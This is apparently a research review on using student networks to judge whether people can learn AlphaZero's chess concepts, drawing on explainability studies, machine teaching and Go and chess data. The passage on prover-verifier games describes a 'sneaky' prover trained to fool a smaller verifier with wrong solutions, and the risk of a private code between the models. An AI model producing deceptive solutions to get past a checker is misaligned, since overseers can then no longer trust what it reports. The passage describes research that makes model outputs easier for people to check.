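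Fernandes and colleagues found that highlights from the trained explanations matched those made by people more closely than highlights from other automatic methods did. For an image task, they also asked three volunteers which explanations were most like their own, and the trained ones ranked first. But they didn't use the explanations to teach people, and an explanation that looks right may not help anyone learn. The attention highlights in the crowdworker study also tended to pick out sensible phrases, yet they gave people no detectable advantage.

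Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had more success by showing people the contents of a student model. Their teacher was a BERT model that distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. After a training phase, crowdworkers had to edit reviews to make the model less confident. They did no better with ordinary highlights than with no explanation. The researchers also trained a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight, to imitate BERT. When people were shown these weights, they could manipulate BERT effectively. The student had evidently captured something about BERT that people could use, though part of the advantage may be that its weights apply to all reviews, while highlights apply to only one.

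### Predicting which explanations people can use

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, come closest to testing a filter like the one in the chess project. In their tests, called SimEvals, they train a network on the same information that people would see in a user study, such as a case with an explanation, and measure how well it answers new questions. Explanations that help the network a lot become candidates for the human study.

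The researchers compared networks and people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, and the human results came from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. The second was to judge whether the output would rise if one feature of the case increased. The third was to detect a fault in a model's training data, where the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each of the second and third tasks, with 20 in each condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

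The explanations included LIME, SHAP, GAM and Anchors. SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction, GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, and Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction.

| Task | Explanation | Network accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
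| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For the first two tasks, the table shows networks that learned from only 16 examples, about the same as the number of practice questions the workers had. For the third task, both the networks and the people had 1,000 data points for each question.

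The first task is weak evidence. The explanation methods rank in the same order for networks and people, but Pruthi and colleagues point out that the differences between methods in the human study were not statistically significant.

The other two tasks are more convincing because people also tried the explanations that had helped the networks little. Three of the six explanations raised the networks' accuracy by more than 30 points, and the same three raised human accuracy by more than 20. The other three raised both by less than 10 points or lowered them. If the networks' results were unrelated to the human ones, the same three would rank highest only 1 time in 20. LIME was the best explanation in one task and the worst in the other, for both networks and people, so the agreement isn't just due to one method being better overall.

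Small differences between networks were not informative. With 16 training examples, the four conditions of the second task ranked in the same order for networks as for people. With 1,000 examples, LIME was still first, but the other three were in reverse order. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences between networks.

A network's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well people will do. With SHAP scores in the second task, people got only 41.4% right, and the whole confidence interval was below 50%. They may have assumed that increasing a feature with a positive score will increase the output, which is not always true. Practice with feedback should have corrected this, but 15 questions were apparently not enough.

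*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to detecting fraudulent transactions, a real task that had already been studied with real users. Networks did no better with any of three kinds of explanation than without one. This result is a poor test of whether networks and people agree, because a human study can also find no difference if it has too few participants. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulated users can't yet replace people, partly because they don't share human cognitive biases.

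People can also improve for reasons unrelated to the material. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive reviews. People did better with similar examples and with LIME highlights, but also with highlights on random words. A comparison with people who saw no explanation would have made all three look useful. The grandmaster study has a similar weakness because it had no control group.

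### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a small language model to make a larger one's solutions to grade-school maths problems easier for people to check. The larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. In each round, a new verifier learned from earlier solutions and then stayed fixed while the prover trained against it.

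A private code could still develop if helpful and sneaky solutions differed in style, because the verifier could then recognise the style without checking the maths. The styles did differ in the first round, when a very small network could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. As the helpful prover was trained, the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end of training, its solutions were as easy to check as those from the model before training, and more of them were correct. A prover trained only to get the right answer was correct even more often, but people found its solutions much harder to check.

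The benefit didn't appear in every version of the training. In one variant, where the prover was rewarded just for convincing the verifier, the verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people didn't get better at judging the solutions from one round to the next. This result comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change. The paper's finding that people have more trouble spotting errors in later sneaky solutions comes from the same pilot and is just as uncertain.

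The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and the solutions became hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases. Still, their results suggest that researchers should try students of several strengths before relying on one. Schut and colleagues don't report such a comparison for their limit of 20% agreement.

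*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that is easier to verify, so the solver doesn't have to give up accuracy. The paper leaves large-scale human evaluation to future work.

### Language models as pupils

Education researchers also use language models as simulated pupils, for example to test tutoring methods. According to *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of this work, the simulations don't capture the spontaneous mistakes or long-term memory of real learners.

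Making a model weaker doesn't necessarily make it more like a human beginner. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment where telling a model to act as a weaker student could lower its scores but did not reliably reproduce real learners' errors. An early AlphaZero checkpoint might also play weakly without making the mistakes that weak human players make.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that simulated students can make a teaching method look more effective than it would be with real students. A tutor trained on them may adapt to errors or rates of learning that never occur in people. The paper recommends comparing how long misconceptions last in simulated and real students, a stricter test than comparing final scores.

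### How closely did networks and people agree?

| Study | What people had to do | Did the human results follow the network's? |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Learn a concept from two examples | Yes, but people gained little |
| *L-WISE* | Learn categories of images | Yes, but the lessons also used altered images |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Predict a model's labels | No detectable differences between people |
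| Chen and colleagues | Answer questions using an explanation | Yes for large differences |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Check solutions to maths problems | Yes in the main experiment |

Networks and people agreed most clearly when people could look at the material while answering. In the two user studies that Chen and colleagues ran themselves, people could see the explanation during the test, and Kirchner's contractors were reading the solution they had to judge. Such studies show whether people can use information, but not whether they can learn from it. The film-review experiment was more like the chess study, in which grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions without AlphaZero's help, and it found no significant difference between a good explanation and a random one. The image lessons in *L-WISE* did help people on later tests without the altered images, so the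 effect of network-guided material can outlast the lesson.

None of these studies taught experts a new strategy. Most participants were crowdworkers or contractors doing short tasks, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. When someone failed to learn "red", the researchers could see that the person had learned something else, such as "red with a border". Nobody can identify mistakes this way when the concept comes from AlphaZero and has no name or agreed description. A grandmaster's years of experience may also contradict the lesson, whereas a crowdworker has little reason to resist a new rule about coloured shapes.

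Future chess studies would need many more answers to detect gains this small. Suppose a lesson raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 35% to 40%, an improvement of the same size as in Milli's test with coloured shapes. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would need about 1,500 answers before the lesson and 1,500 after, even if all the answers were independent, whereas the four grandmasters together gave about 52 before and 52 after.

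## Why might a network and a person find different things easy to learn?

Each difference between the student network and a human learner can bias the student test towards passing concepts that people can't learn or rejecting concepts they could learn.

### The student is a younger copy of the teacher

The student network has the same layers and board encoding as AlphaZero, and its weights come from an early stage of AlphaZero's training. Self-play then turned those weights into AlphaZero's through a long series of small changes. No comparable series of changes connects a grandmaster's knowledge to AlphaZero's.

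If the student network already computes the features that a concept needs, training only has to change how much those features affect its choice of move. Suppose AlphaZero bases a regrouping plan on a mixture of open lines and distances that players have no word for. A student that already computes this mixture could learn the plan easily, while a person would first have to notice that the mixture exists. The filter would then accept a concept that is very hard for people to learn.

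It is unclear how much the student inherits, because it predates the stage at which McGrath and colleagues' probes typically began to detect human chess ideas. It probably lacks many features that any grandmaster has, so it could fail to learn a concept that builds on ordinary knowledge of pawn structure, even if a grandmaster would learn it at once. A later checkpoint would fail on such concepts less often, but it would also share more of AlphaZero's private features.

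### Hundreds of positions or four

For each concept, the student network learned from AlphaZero's full move probabilities in perhaps hundreds of positions, while a grandmaster saw four puzzles with their solutions. According to the preprint, each solution showed the line that AlphaZero's search visited most, along with the second and third most visited moves at the first steps.

The student therefore has an advantage with concepts that consist of slight tendencies. If AlphaZero retreats a bishop a little more often in a certain pawn structure, the pattern can be detected in hundreds of positions but not in four. People have the advantage when one line of play shows the reason for a move. A player who has seen a queen sacrifice work only because of a pawn on h6 can look for that pawn in the next game. The student isn't given the line and learns only from the move probabilities.

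One endgame puzzle in the preprint shows why AlphaZero's move probabilities matter. The position was drawn, and AlphaZero moved its rook to d1, while the grandmaster wanted to play either the rook or the king to e1. Schut and colleagues describe the puzzle as a shortcoming of their method because many other moves were viable. A player who sees only AlphaZero's move may look for a reason to prefer it when there is none. The student network can learn that several moves are about equally good if AlphaZero's policy spreads its probability over them.

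The test scores only the student's top move, so the student gets credit for copying an arbitrary preference. The researchers chose not to filter puzzles by how much better the best move was than the alternatives. They explain that AlphaZero's value estimates are noisy, and that filtering this way would have left mostly tactical positions.

### Playing without calculating

The student plays without search, so it can find AlphaZero's move just by recognising a type of position, even when the move works only because of a long tactical line. A person who recognises the same type of position still has to check that line before playing the move. Using the student to select concepts therefore favours those that are easy to imitate but hard for people to use.

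The filter could also reject useful concepts if the student network never calculates. Some good advice tells a player what to calculate, such as "look one move past the point where you seem to lose the queen". A person can follow that advice in many positions, but the student gains nothing from it unless the training also teaches it which first moves tend to work.

People's limited ability to calculate also affects which moves they like. In one puzzle from the preprint, the grandmaster sacrificed a bishop on h7, which leads to a draw according to AlphaZero's analysis. AlphaZero instead kept its advantage with a quiet pawn move to f3. The player had considered other quiet moves, and afterwards called the decision to sacrifice "too emotional".

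Such attacks are also easier for a person to calculate. If a player considers three moves at each turn and the opponent has three sensible replies, looking three moves ahead for each side gives 3⁶ = 729 lines. If every reply is forced, there are only 3³ = 27. A person can check 27 lines much more reliably than 729, so a quiet plan has to look considerably better before it is worth the risk.

### Habits from human chess

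Schut and colleagues suggest that human players approach a position with fixed expectations about which ideas matter. Beginners learn three "golden rules" for the opening: control the centre, develop the pieces and bring the king to safety. Players also learn to value material. AlphaZero was not taught these rules. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it readily switches between sides of the board.

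In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a knight that is already in play to f4, and two moves later returns the other knight to its starting square on g1. The usual advice is to finish developing before moving a developed piece again. The grandmaster found the first knight move but missed the retreat, which he or she liked after seeing the analysis. After the lesson, the grandmaster solved two more of the concept's four puzzles than before, which is a hint that a lesson can overcome such habits.

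An AlphaZero checkpoint also has habits, but they come from self-play. Testing a concept on the checkpoint therefore can't measure how strongly that concept conflicts with what people have been taught, and the test will tend to pass concepts that players resist.

The explanation is plausible, but Schut and colleagues present it as speculation and don't test it. The human habits can also make sense for human players. A player who will notice every threat can safely leave the king in the centre, but someone who overlooks a threat once in 20 games may score better by castling early, even in positions where AlphaZero is right to wait.

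### A correct move that loses winning chances

In some positions, a person can understand AlphaZero's idea and still reject it. The preprint's clearest example is a queen endgame with Black to move on move 58. AlphaZero pushes a pawn to g4. White takes the pawn, Black's queen recaptures, and Black can then give enough checks to draw.

The grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but called the pawn move, g4, "practically definitely a wrong move". Black could have moved the queen to d2 instead, which carried no risk and would have made White's defence harder. The grandmaster explained that many moves draw, but g4 is the worst of them in practice because it gives White no chance to make a mistake.

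Suppose White would make a losing mistake one time in ten after the queen move and draw otherwise. Black's expected score would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 after g4. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it evaluates both moves as if the opponent were as strong as it is, and rates both as draws. The PNAS version doesn't include this position in its main text but makes the same general point, that AlphaZero "is trained to play optimally rather than competitively".

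A grandmaster who rejects g4 gets the puzzle wrong, although more teaching would not help and the grandmaster may be right to reject it. The student network's training rewards only agreement with AlphaZero, so if a concept has many prototypes like this one, the student can pass while people decline to use what they have learned.

AlphaZero and people also treat time differently. AlphaZero's training includes no penalty for winning slowly, so it can spend many moves regrouping. People have limited time and energy, so they often simplify a winning position to finish the game. According to the preprint, the lack of a time penalty may produce concepts that are difficult for people to learn. The student network doesn't have this difficulty because it only has to find one move at a time.

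### The same examples, opposite conclusions

A small example shows how expectations affect learning. A teacher has a concept in mind, either "red" or "square", and shows two red squares as positive examples. One learner thinks that concepts are usually about colour and gives "red" a prior probability of 0.8. A second learner gives it 0.2.

By Bayes' rule, each learner multiplies the prior probability of a concept by the probability of the observed labels if that concept is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under both concepts, a red square is certain to be a positive example, so the multiplier is 1 and the probabilities don't change, no matter how many red squares the learners see. The first learner still believes "red" with probability 0.8, and the second still believes "square" with probability 0.8.

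A blue square labelled positive has probability 0 if the concept is "red" and 1 if the concept is "square", so both learners are now certain that the concept is "square".

Chess lessons also depend on such decisive examples. Suppose 5% of a concept's prototypes distinguish it from a more familiar idea. A grandmaster given four puzzles has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of seeing at least one of them, while a student network given 200 training positions has a chance of over 99.9%. Most grandmasters would therefore see only puzzles that also fit the familiar idea, and they could fail to learn the concept because of the choice of puzzles, even if the concept itself was easy.

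### When the teacher misjudges the learner

Machine teaching studies how to choose the best examples for a given learner. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner. Their learner gives each hypothesis a score, which starts at its prior probability. Whenever an example contradicts a hypothesis, the learner multiplies that hypothesis's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. The learner then picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its score.

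If η is 0.9, two blue squares reduce the score of "red" to 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for the learner who gives it a prior of 0.8, while "square" stays at 0.2. The probability of "red" is now 0.008/0.208, or about 4%. A teacher who mistakenly thought that the learner had no preference would expect about 1%, but the lesson still works because the learner now strongly favors "square".

Devidze and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Suppose the teacher's estimate of each prior probability is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, and the teacher chooses examples to bring the learner's error down to ε. The actual error is then at most

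ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

In the example, the teacher's estimate of 0.5 is 0.625 times the true prior for "red" and 2.5 times the true prior for "square". The error can therefore be at most 2.5/0.625 = 4 times the target.

Misjudging the learning rate is more dangerous. If η is really 0.2, two blue squares reduce the score of "red" only to 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.512, and the learner still gives "red" a probability of 72%. It would take 21 blue squares to bring this below 4%, but a teacher who assumed a rate of 0.9 would have stopped after two. Devidze and colleagues prove that, for any size of mistake about the learning rate, there are teaching problems where the learner's final error is at least one half, which is no better than tossing a coin.

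This is a worst case, and they found that the main cause was a wrong estimate of when to stop teaching. They suggest measuring the learner's real progress during the lesson. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, take a similar approach for a teacher and learner that use different features. Their teacher can't fully observe the learner's model, so it gives the learner exams. They prove that a learner can learn faster with this teacher than without one.

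Researchers can infer very little about a grandmaster's learning rate from the student network. Every lesson had a fixed length, so the players may have failed to learn some concepts only because they needed more puzzles.

The result about priors is also limited because scores in this model never rise, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the examples are. No set of puzzles could teach this kind of learner a concept unlike anything it has considered. Real players can invent new hypotheses, but the theorem doesn't cover that. It applies better to concepts that combine familiar ideas in an unusual way, as many of AlphaZero's seem to.

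### Expertise and a shared view of the problem

A teacher and a student may also differ in which things they see as similar. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, using items arranged on a grid. The teacher knows the labels and reveals one labelled example from each class, and the student has to label the rest. They rearranged items so that the teacher's grid no longer matched the student's. The teacher's representational alignment with the student is how closely the two grids match.

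In an experiment where machines taught 480 people, better alignment generally led to more correct labels. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 was about as effective as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rates in their analysis after the lessons, so people weren't taught at each error rate.

AlphaZero makes few errors by human standards, but it probably represents chess positions differently from a person. The student network is a checkpoint of AlphaZero, so its representations are likely to be much closer to AlphaZero's than a person's are. The student test therefore measures AlphaZero's teaching under unusually good conditions, and will tend to pass some strategies that people can't learn.

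In the experiment, the benefit of high alignment was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid, and several people labelled the items in tile-like patterns. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people have a strong prior against classes arranged in columns. Like the learner who expects colour to matter, these people may have needed examples that ruled out their first guess.

### Which other students could researchers use?

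The easiest change would be to keep the AlphaZero checkpoint but teach it under conditions closer to a grandmaster's. Researchers could give it four prototypes instead of the full training set, let it run a short search before each move, and average the results over many different sets of four. Chen and colleagues' work offers some support for this. In one task, networks that learned from few examples came closer to people's ranking of the explanations than networks that learned from many. However, four positions might hardly change a network's play, and the filter would then reject nearly everything. Schut and colleagues report no test of this kind.

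A student trained on human games would address a different problem, because it would start with something like human habits. It wouldn't need AlphaZero's architecture, since the training and the test use only move probabilities. The main drawback is that researchers would have to train a new network that plays well enough to be useful. Top players have also produced far fewer games than AlphaZero did in training, so researchers might have to add games by weaker players, and the student would then learn those players' habits.

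Such a student would also find many of AlphaZero's positions unfamiliar, which Schut and colleagues tried to avoid in their control lessons. But grandmasters find them unfamiliar too, so this may make the student better at predicting what people can learn. The student would still learn by adjusting its weights over many examples, and would still be trained to match AlphaZero's move in a drawn endgame. The preprint and the main text of the PNAS version describe only AlphaZero checkpoints as students.

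Researchers could also use several student networks of different kinds and keep a concept only if most of them learn it. Suppose each student passes 10% of the concepts that people can't learn and rejects 30% of those they can. If the students' errors are independent, requiring at least two of three students to learn a concept would pass about 3% of the concepts people can't learn and keep 78% of those they can. Requiring all three would reduce the first figure to 0.1%, but the second would fall to 34%.

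Teaching three student networks takes about three times as much computation as teaching one, which is manageable, but making their errors independent is harder. Three neural networks that learn from the same move probabilities could all pick up a pattern that no person would notice, and adding a fourth would not help. Each student should probably also get its own examples. In simulations by Sucholutsky and colleagues, a teacher who had to choose one set of examples for a whole class did well when the class had one student, but average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew. Pruthi and colleagues compared several students to check the scores they gave to explanations, not to select material for people.

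The most direct remedy is a model of the learner fitted to people's actual errors. Qian, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Human Learnability of Abstract Network Representations*, used such a model for a much simpler task, in which people see a sequence of items and learn which ones tend to follow which. People blur the sequence in memory, so they partly confuse the next item with later ones. If A is the table of true transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix, the model says that people learn

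f(A) = (1 − e^(−β)) A (I − e^(−β)A)^(−1).

This is a weighted average of the transitions over one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The parameter β measures the learner's accuracy. At β = 5, the true one-step transitions get over 99% of the weight. Earlier experiments with people found an average β of about 0.3, which gives the one-step transitions 26% of the weight.

Qian and colleagues then calculated which sequence would bring the blurred version closest to the truth. When the items form clusters, it usually helps to exaggerate the links within clusters and play down those between them, so the best lesson for an inaccurate learner can be a distorted one. These results come from calculations and simulations, and they concern how to present material, not which ideas are worth teaching.

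A chess version would need far more than one parameter. It would have to predict which moves a player considers, how far the player calculates and how much solving a puzzle changes the player's judgement. Fitting it would require answers from many players before and after lessons, including lessons that failed. Most of those players would be below grandmaster level, and a model of their errors might not apply to the world's best players.

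## Can people learn from superhuman systems without a student filter?

Go and chess players learned from superhuman programs years before anyone tested a concept on a student network. They studied the programs' games and analysis and kept what they could use. Researchers have also had machines write out rules for people to follow, searched for strategies that need little calculation, and proposed that machines teach by conversation. If any of these methods works as well as selecting concepts with a student network, the filter isn't worth the extra work.

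### What happened to professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The turning point in their data is 2016 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs followed. To judge a move, they had a superhuman program called KataGo choose its own move in the same position and then compared the two:

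quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the player's move has a quality of 97. The analysis covers the first 60 moves of each game. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the data. This move tended to come later as the record of past games grew, but it began to come earlier again after the superhuman programs appeared.

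The table gives the regression results in percentage points of win rate, after adjusting for the player and the move number. The baseline is an ordinary move from before the superhuman programs.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If gains of 0.6 points per move simply add up, a player of the new standard would be about 18 points ahead of an equally talented player of the old one by move 60.

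New moves improved by 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary moves, though they remained slightly worse than ordinary ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs improved human play partly by encouraging novelty. But the regression counts only the first new move in each game as new. If nearly every game lasted 60 moves, the extra improvement in new moves would add about 0.01 points to an average gain of 0.6. Novelty may matter more than this calculation implies, since the later moves, which the regression counts as ordinary, are also played in unfamiliar positions.

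The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes two studies with better evidence. In one, the quality of Go moves stayed flat until a free superhuman program came out in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo's match. Move quality then rose by more than half a point within a year and levelled off at about two points. In the other, Korean players who were in the army at the time and had no access to the new program didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

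Military service could also have left the soldiers less time to practise. Still, both results suggest that players benefited more from having a program to use than from seeing AlphaGo's published games. With a program, a player can try a favourite move and see how it fails, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not do.

### Memorised moves or learned ideas?

A player who copies a program's move without understanding it gets the same quality score as one who knows why the move works. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human Go moves match those of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Copying is one obvious explanation for this rise.

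Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain all of the improvement. They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the quality of the rest still rose. Move quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21. Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, so that moves copied from those games would no longer count as new.

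These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but players can also memorise local sequences. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, and can use one on move 30, when the board as a whole is new. The first test is also less strict than it looks, because KataGo dates from 2019. Players in 2017 and 2018 were learning from other programs, whose moves can differ from KataGo's and still be almost as good.

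Players appear to have learned joseki from machines. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with David Silver of DeepMind about AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training. He says that it rediscovered the joseki people play, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study and use in competition. He also says that players are taught when young to place moves like AlphaGo's move 37 on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

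Silver worked on both systems, so he isn't a neutral source. But his two examples show why game records can't answer the question. A joseki is a sequence that a player can memorise, while the lesson of move 37 is about when to break a rule. Learning either would appear in the records as better moves. To find out which a player had learned, a researcher would have to use pairs of positions that look alike but need different moves, as with the queen sacrifice that works only if Black's pawn is on h6.

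Game records don't contain such controlled pairs or players' reasons. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* draws on 31,559 human games from 2016 to 2024, but these can't show which of the programs' ideas players studied and gave up on.

In Go, hundreds of professionals tried the programs' ideas, and the ones they could use spread without a student network to select them. A student network would probably add little for common openings, because players meet these positions constantly and soon find out what works. It might help more with a rare plan, since a player might not see four examples of it in a year. Even then, most of the benefit would come from collecting the prototypes, which Schut and colleagues do before the student test.

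### AlphaZero's ideas in human chess

The chess evidence is weaker, and much of it concerns one player. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta argue that at least Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero. They treat its introduction as an outside shock and call their results the first causal evidence that AI can affect how people produce ideas. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints their abstract in *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022). Schut and colleagues cite the same work but describe the question of whether players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas as preliminary.

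Carlsen paid attention to AlphaZero. In 2019 he called it his hero and said he had become "a very different player in terms of style". The magazine New In Chess describes him pushing his h-file pawn towards the opponent's king at a tournament in Stavanger that year, an idea that has its own chapter in a book about AlphaZero's games. In his game against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, he chose AlphaZero's favourite seventh move against Black's opening.

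The effect on Carlsen's results is harder to establish. Marginal Revolution accepts that the h-pawn idea and a greater willingness to put the queen on a1 came from AlphaZero, but notes that plenty of weaker players had always liked such moves. The post estimates that AlphaZero's ideas barely improved top players' moves, and that basic endgame study would help far more. It adds that Carlsen's later opponents were not beating him with surprise queen moves to a1.

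Carlsen went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020. Bilalić and colleagues measured how close his moves were to Stockfish's in each year of his career. His play in 2018 and 2019 was among his best, but not quite as accurate as in the early 2010s, before AlphaZero existed.

They found the same for other top players. Their data covers 11.6 million moves from games that involved the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors or the top 20 seniors of each year from 1985 to 2021. Play mostly improved gradually, with a clear jump among juniors around 1999, when strong programs and the internet became widely available. The researchers found no comparable jump after neural-network programs arrived. In 2020 and 2021, the top players and the juniors even played worse, perhaps because of shorter time limits or the pandemic.

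The difference between chess and Go may be due to how good the earlier programs were. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best chess programs before AlphaZero were rated around 3050, compared with 2850 for the best human players. In Go, a leading earlier program was rated only about 2000, compared with almost 4000 for the best human player. The new systems then passed 5000. Go players could suddenly learn from programs much stronger than themselves, which chess players had been able to do for over a decade.

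Accuracy can also miss a change in style. Suppose a player learns from AlphaZero to give up a pawn for long-term activity. These positions are difficult for both sides. The player may make more mistakes than in a quiet game but still win more often, because the opponent makes even more. The study leaves out the first ten moves of each game, where a player can most easily use an opening idea from a program.

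Ratings can hide improvement as well, because they compare players only with each other. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) studies chess results after Stockfish added a neural network in September 2020, which gave every player free access to much better analysis. By the end of 2021, the share of draws in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points, although the distribution of ratings had hardly changed. If everyone makes fewer mistakes, more games end in draws and ratings need not change. But better-memorised openings would also produce more draws, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the Go data.

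Practice against a machine can help even if its play contains no new ideas. *Training With AI* studied the spread of early chess computers, which were weaker than the best players, and found that people with access to them improved. The computers were an imperfect substitute for human training partners, because people who trained with them did not learn to exploit the mistakes typical of human opponents. A player who trains mainly on AlphaZero's solutions could have the same problem.

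### Rules that a machine writes for people

Another route is to have the machine output what it has learned in readable form. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner can teach this to a person, who then does better at the task than someone who studied only the training data.

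Michie's last standard and Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept both require a pupil who improves. Schut and colleagues allow the pupil to be another network, but Michie requires a person, as well as a comparison with people who see the same examples without the rule. The four grandmasters saw only examples, so they would be the comparison group under Michie's standard.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested the standard in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns from examples and writes its answer as logical rules. People could not work out a relational concept from the examples, but they could apply the computer's definition correctly. In a separate experiment, people found rules harder to understand when the rules relied on an intermediate idea without a meaningful name. None of AlphaZero's concept vectors has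 a name, so chess players may have similar trouble understanding them.

Reading a rule can also make people play worse. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Compared with people who learned by themselves, those taught with some rules played significantly better, but those taught with others played significantly worse. The researchers explain the difference with a "cognitive window". To help, a rule must be simple enough to take in, and applying it must take less mental work than solving the problem without it.

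Suppose a player can find the right move by checking eight lines. A rule that requires checking three conditions could save time, but one that requires checking twelve would slow the player down, even if it always gave the right answer. A student network can handle long rules easily, so it would be a poor test of whether they help people. Researchers could still use it to check whether a proposed rule leads to better moves before they test the rule on people.

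This is hard to apply to AlphaZero because someone must first turn a concept vector into a rule. Schut and colleagues' descriptions are too vague for a player to follow, and a precise description might include so many conditions that it falls outside the window.

### Strategies designed for limited planning

Instead of finding a superhuman strategy and then checking whether people can use it, researchers can search only among strategies that people could carry out. Falk Lieder, Frederick Callaway and their colleagues do this by charging each strategy for the thinking it requires:

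score = expected reward − cost of thinking.

In an example with invented numbers, a traveller has to choose one of four routes. On each route, the first stop is worth either +2 or −2 points, and the final destination is worth either +40 or −40. Each value is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The traveller loses 1 point for each value looked up in advance.

One strategy is to look up the first stops until a good one turns up. If the first three are all bad, the traveller takes the fourth route without looking. This takes 1.75 lookups on average, which use 1.75 points. The traveller finds a good first stop seven times in eight, for an expected gain of 7/8 × 2 = 1.75 points, so the net gain is zero. Using the same strategy on the final destinations also uses 1.75 points, but the expected gain is 7/8 × 40 = 35. The better strategy is therefore to look up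 the final destinations and stop at the first good one, which is easy to remember and follow.

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022), Callaway and colleagues built a computer tutor that taught people a strategy of this kind, for tasks where immediate rewards are a poor guide to long-term results. People who practised with the tutor improved more than people trained conventionally. The benefit lasted and carried over to a harder task.

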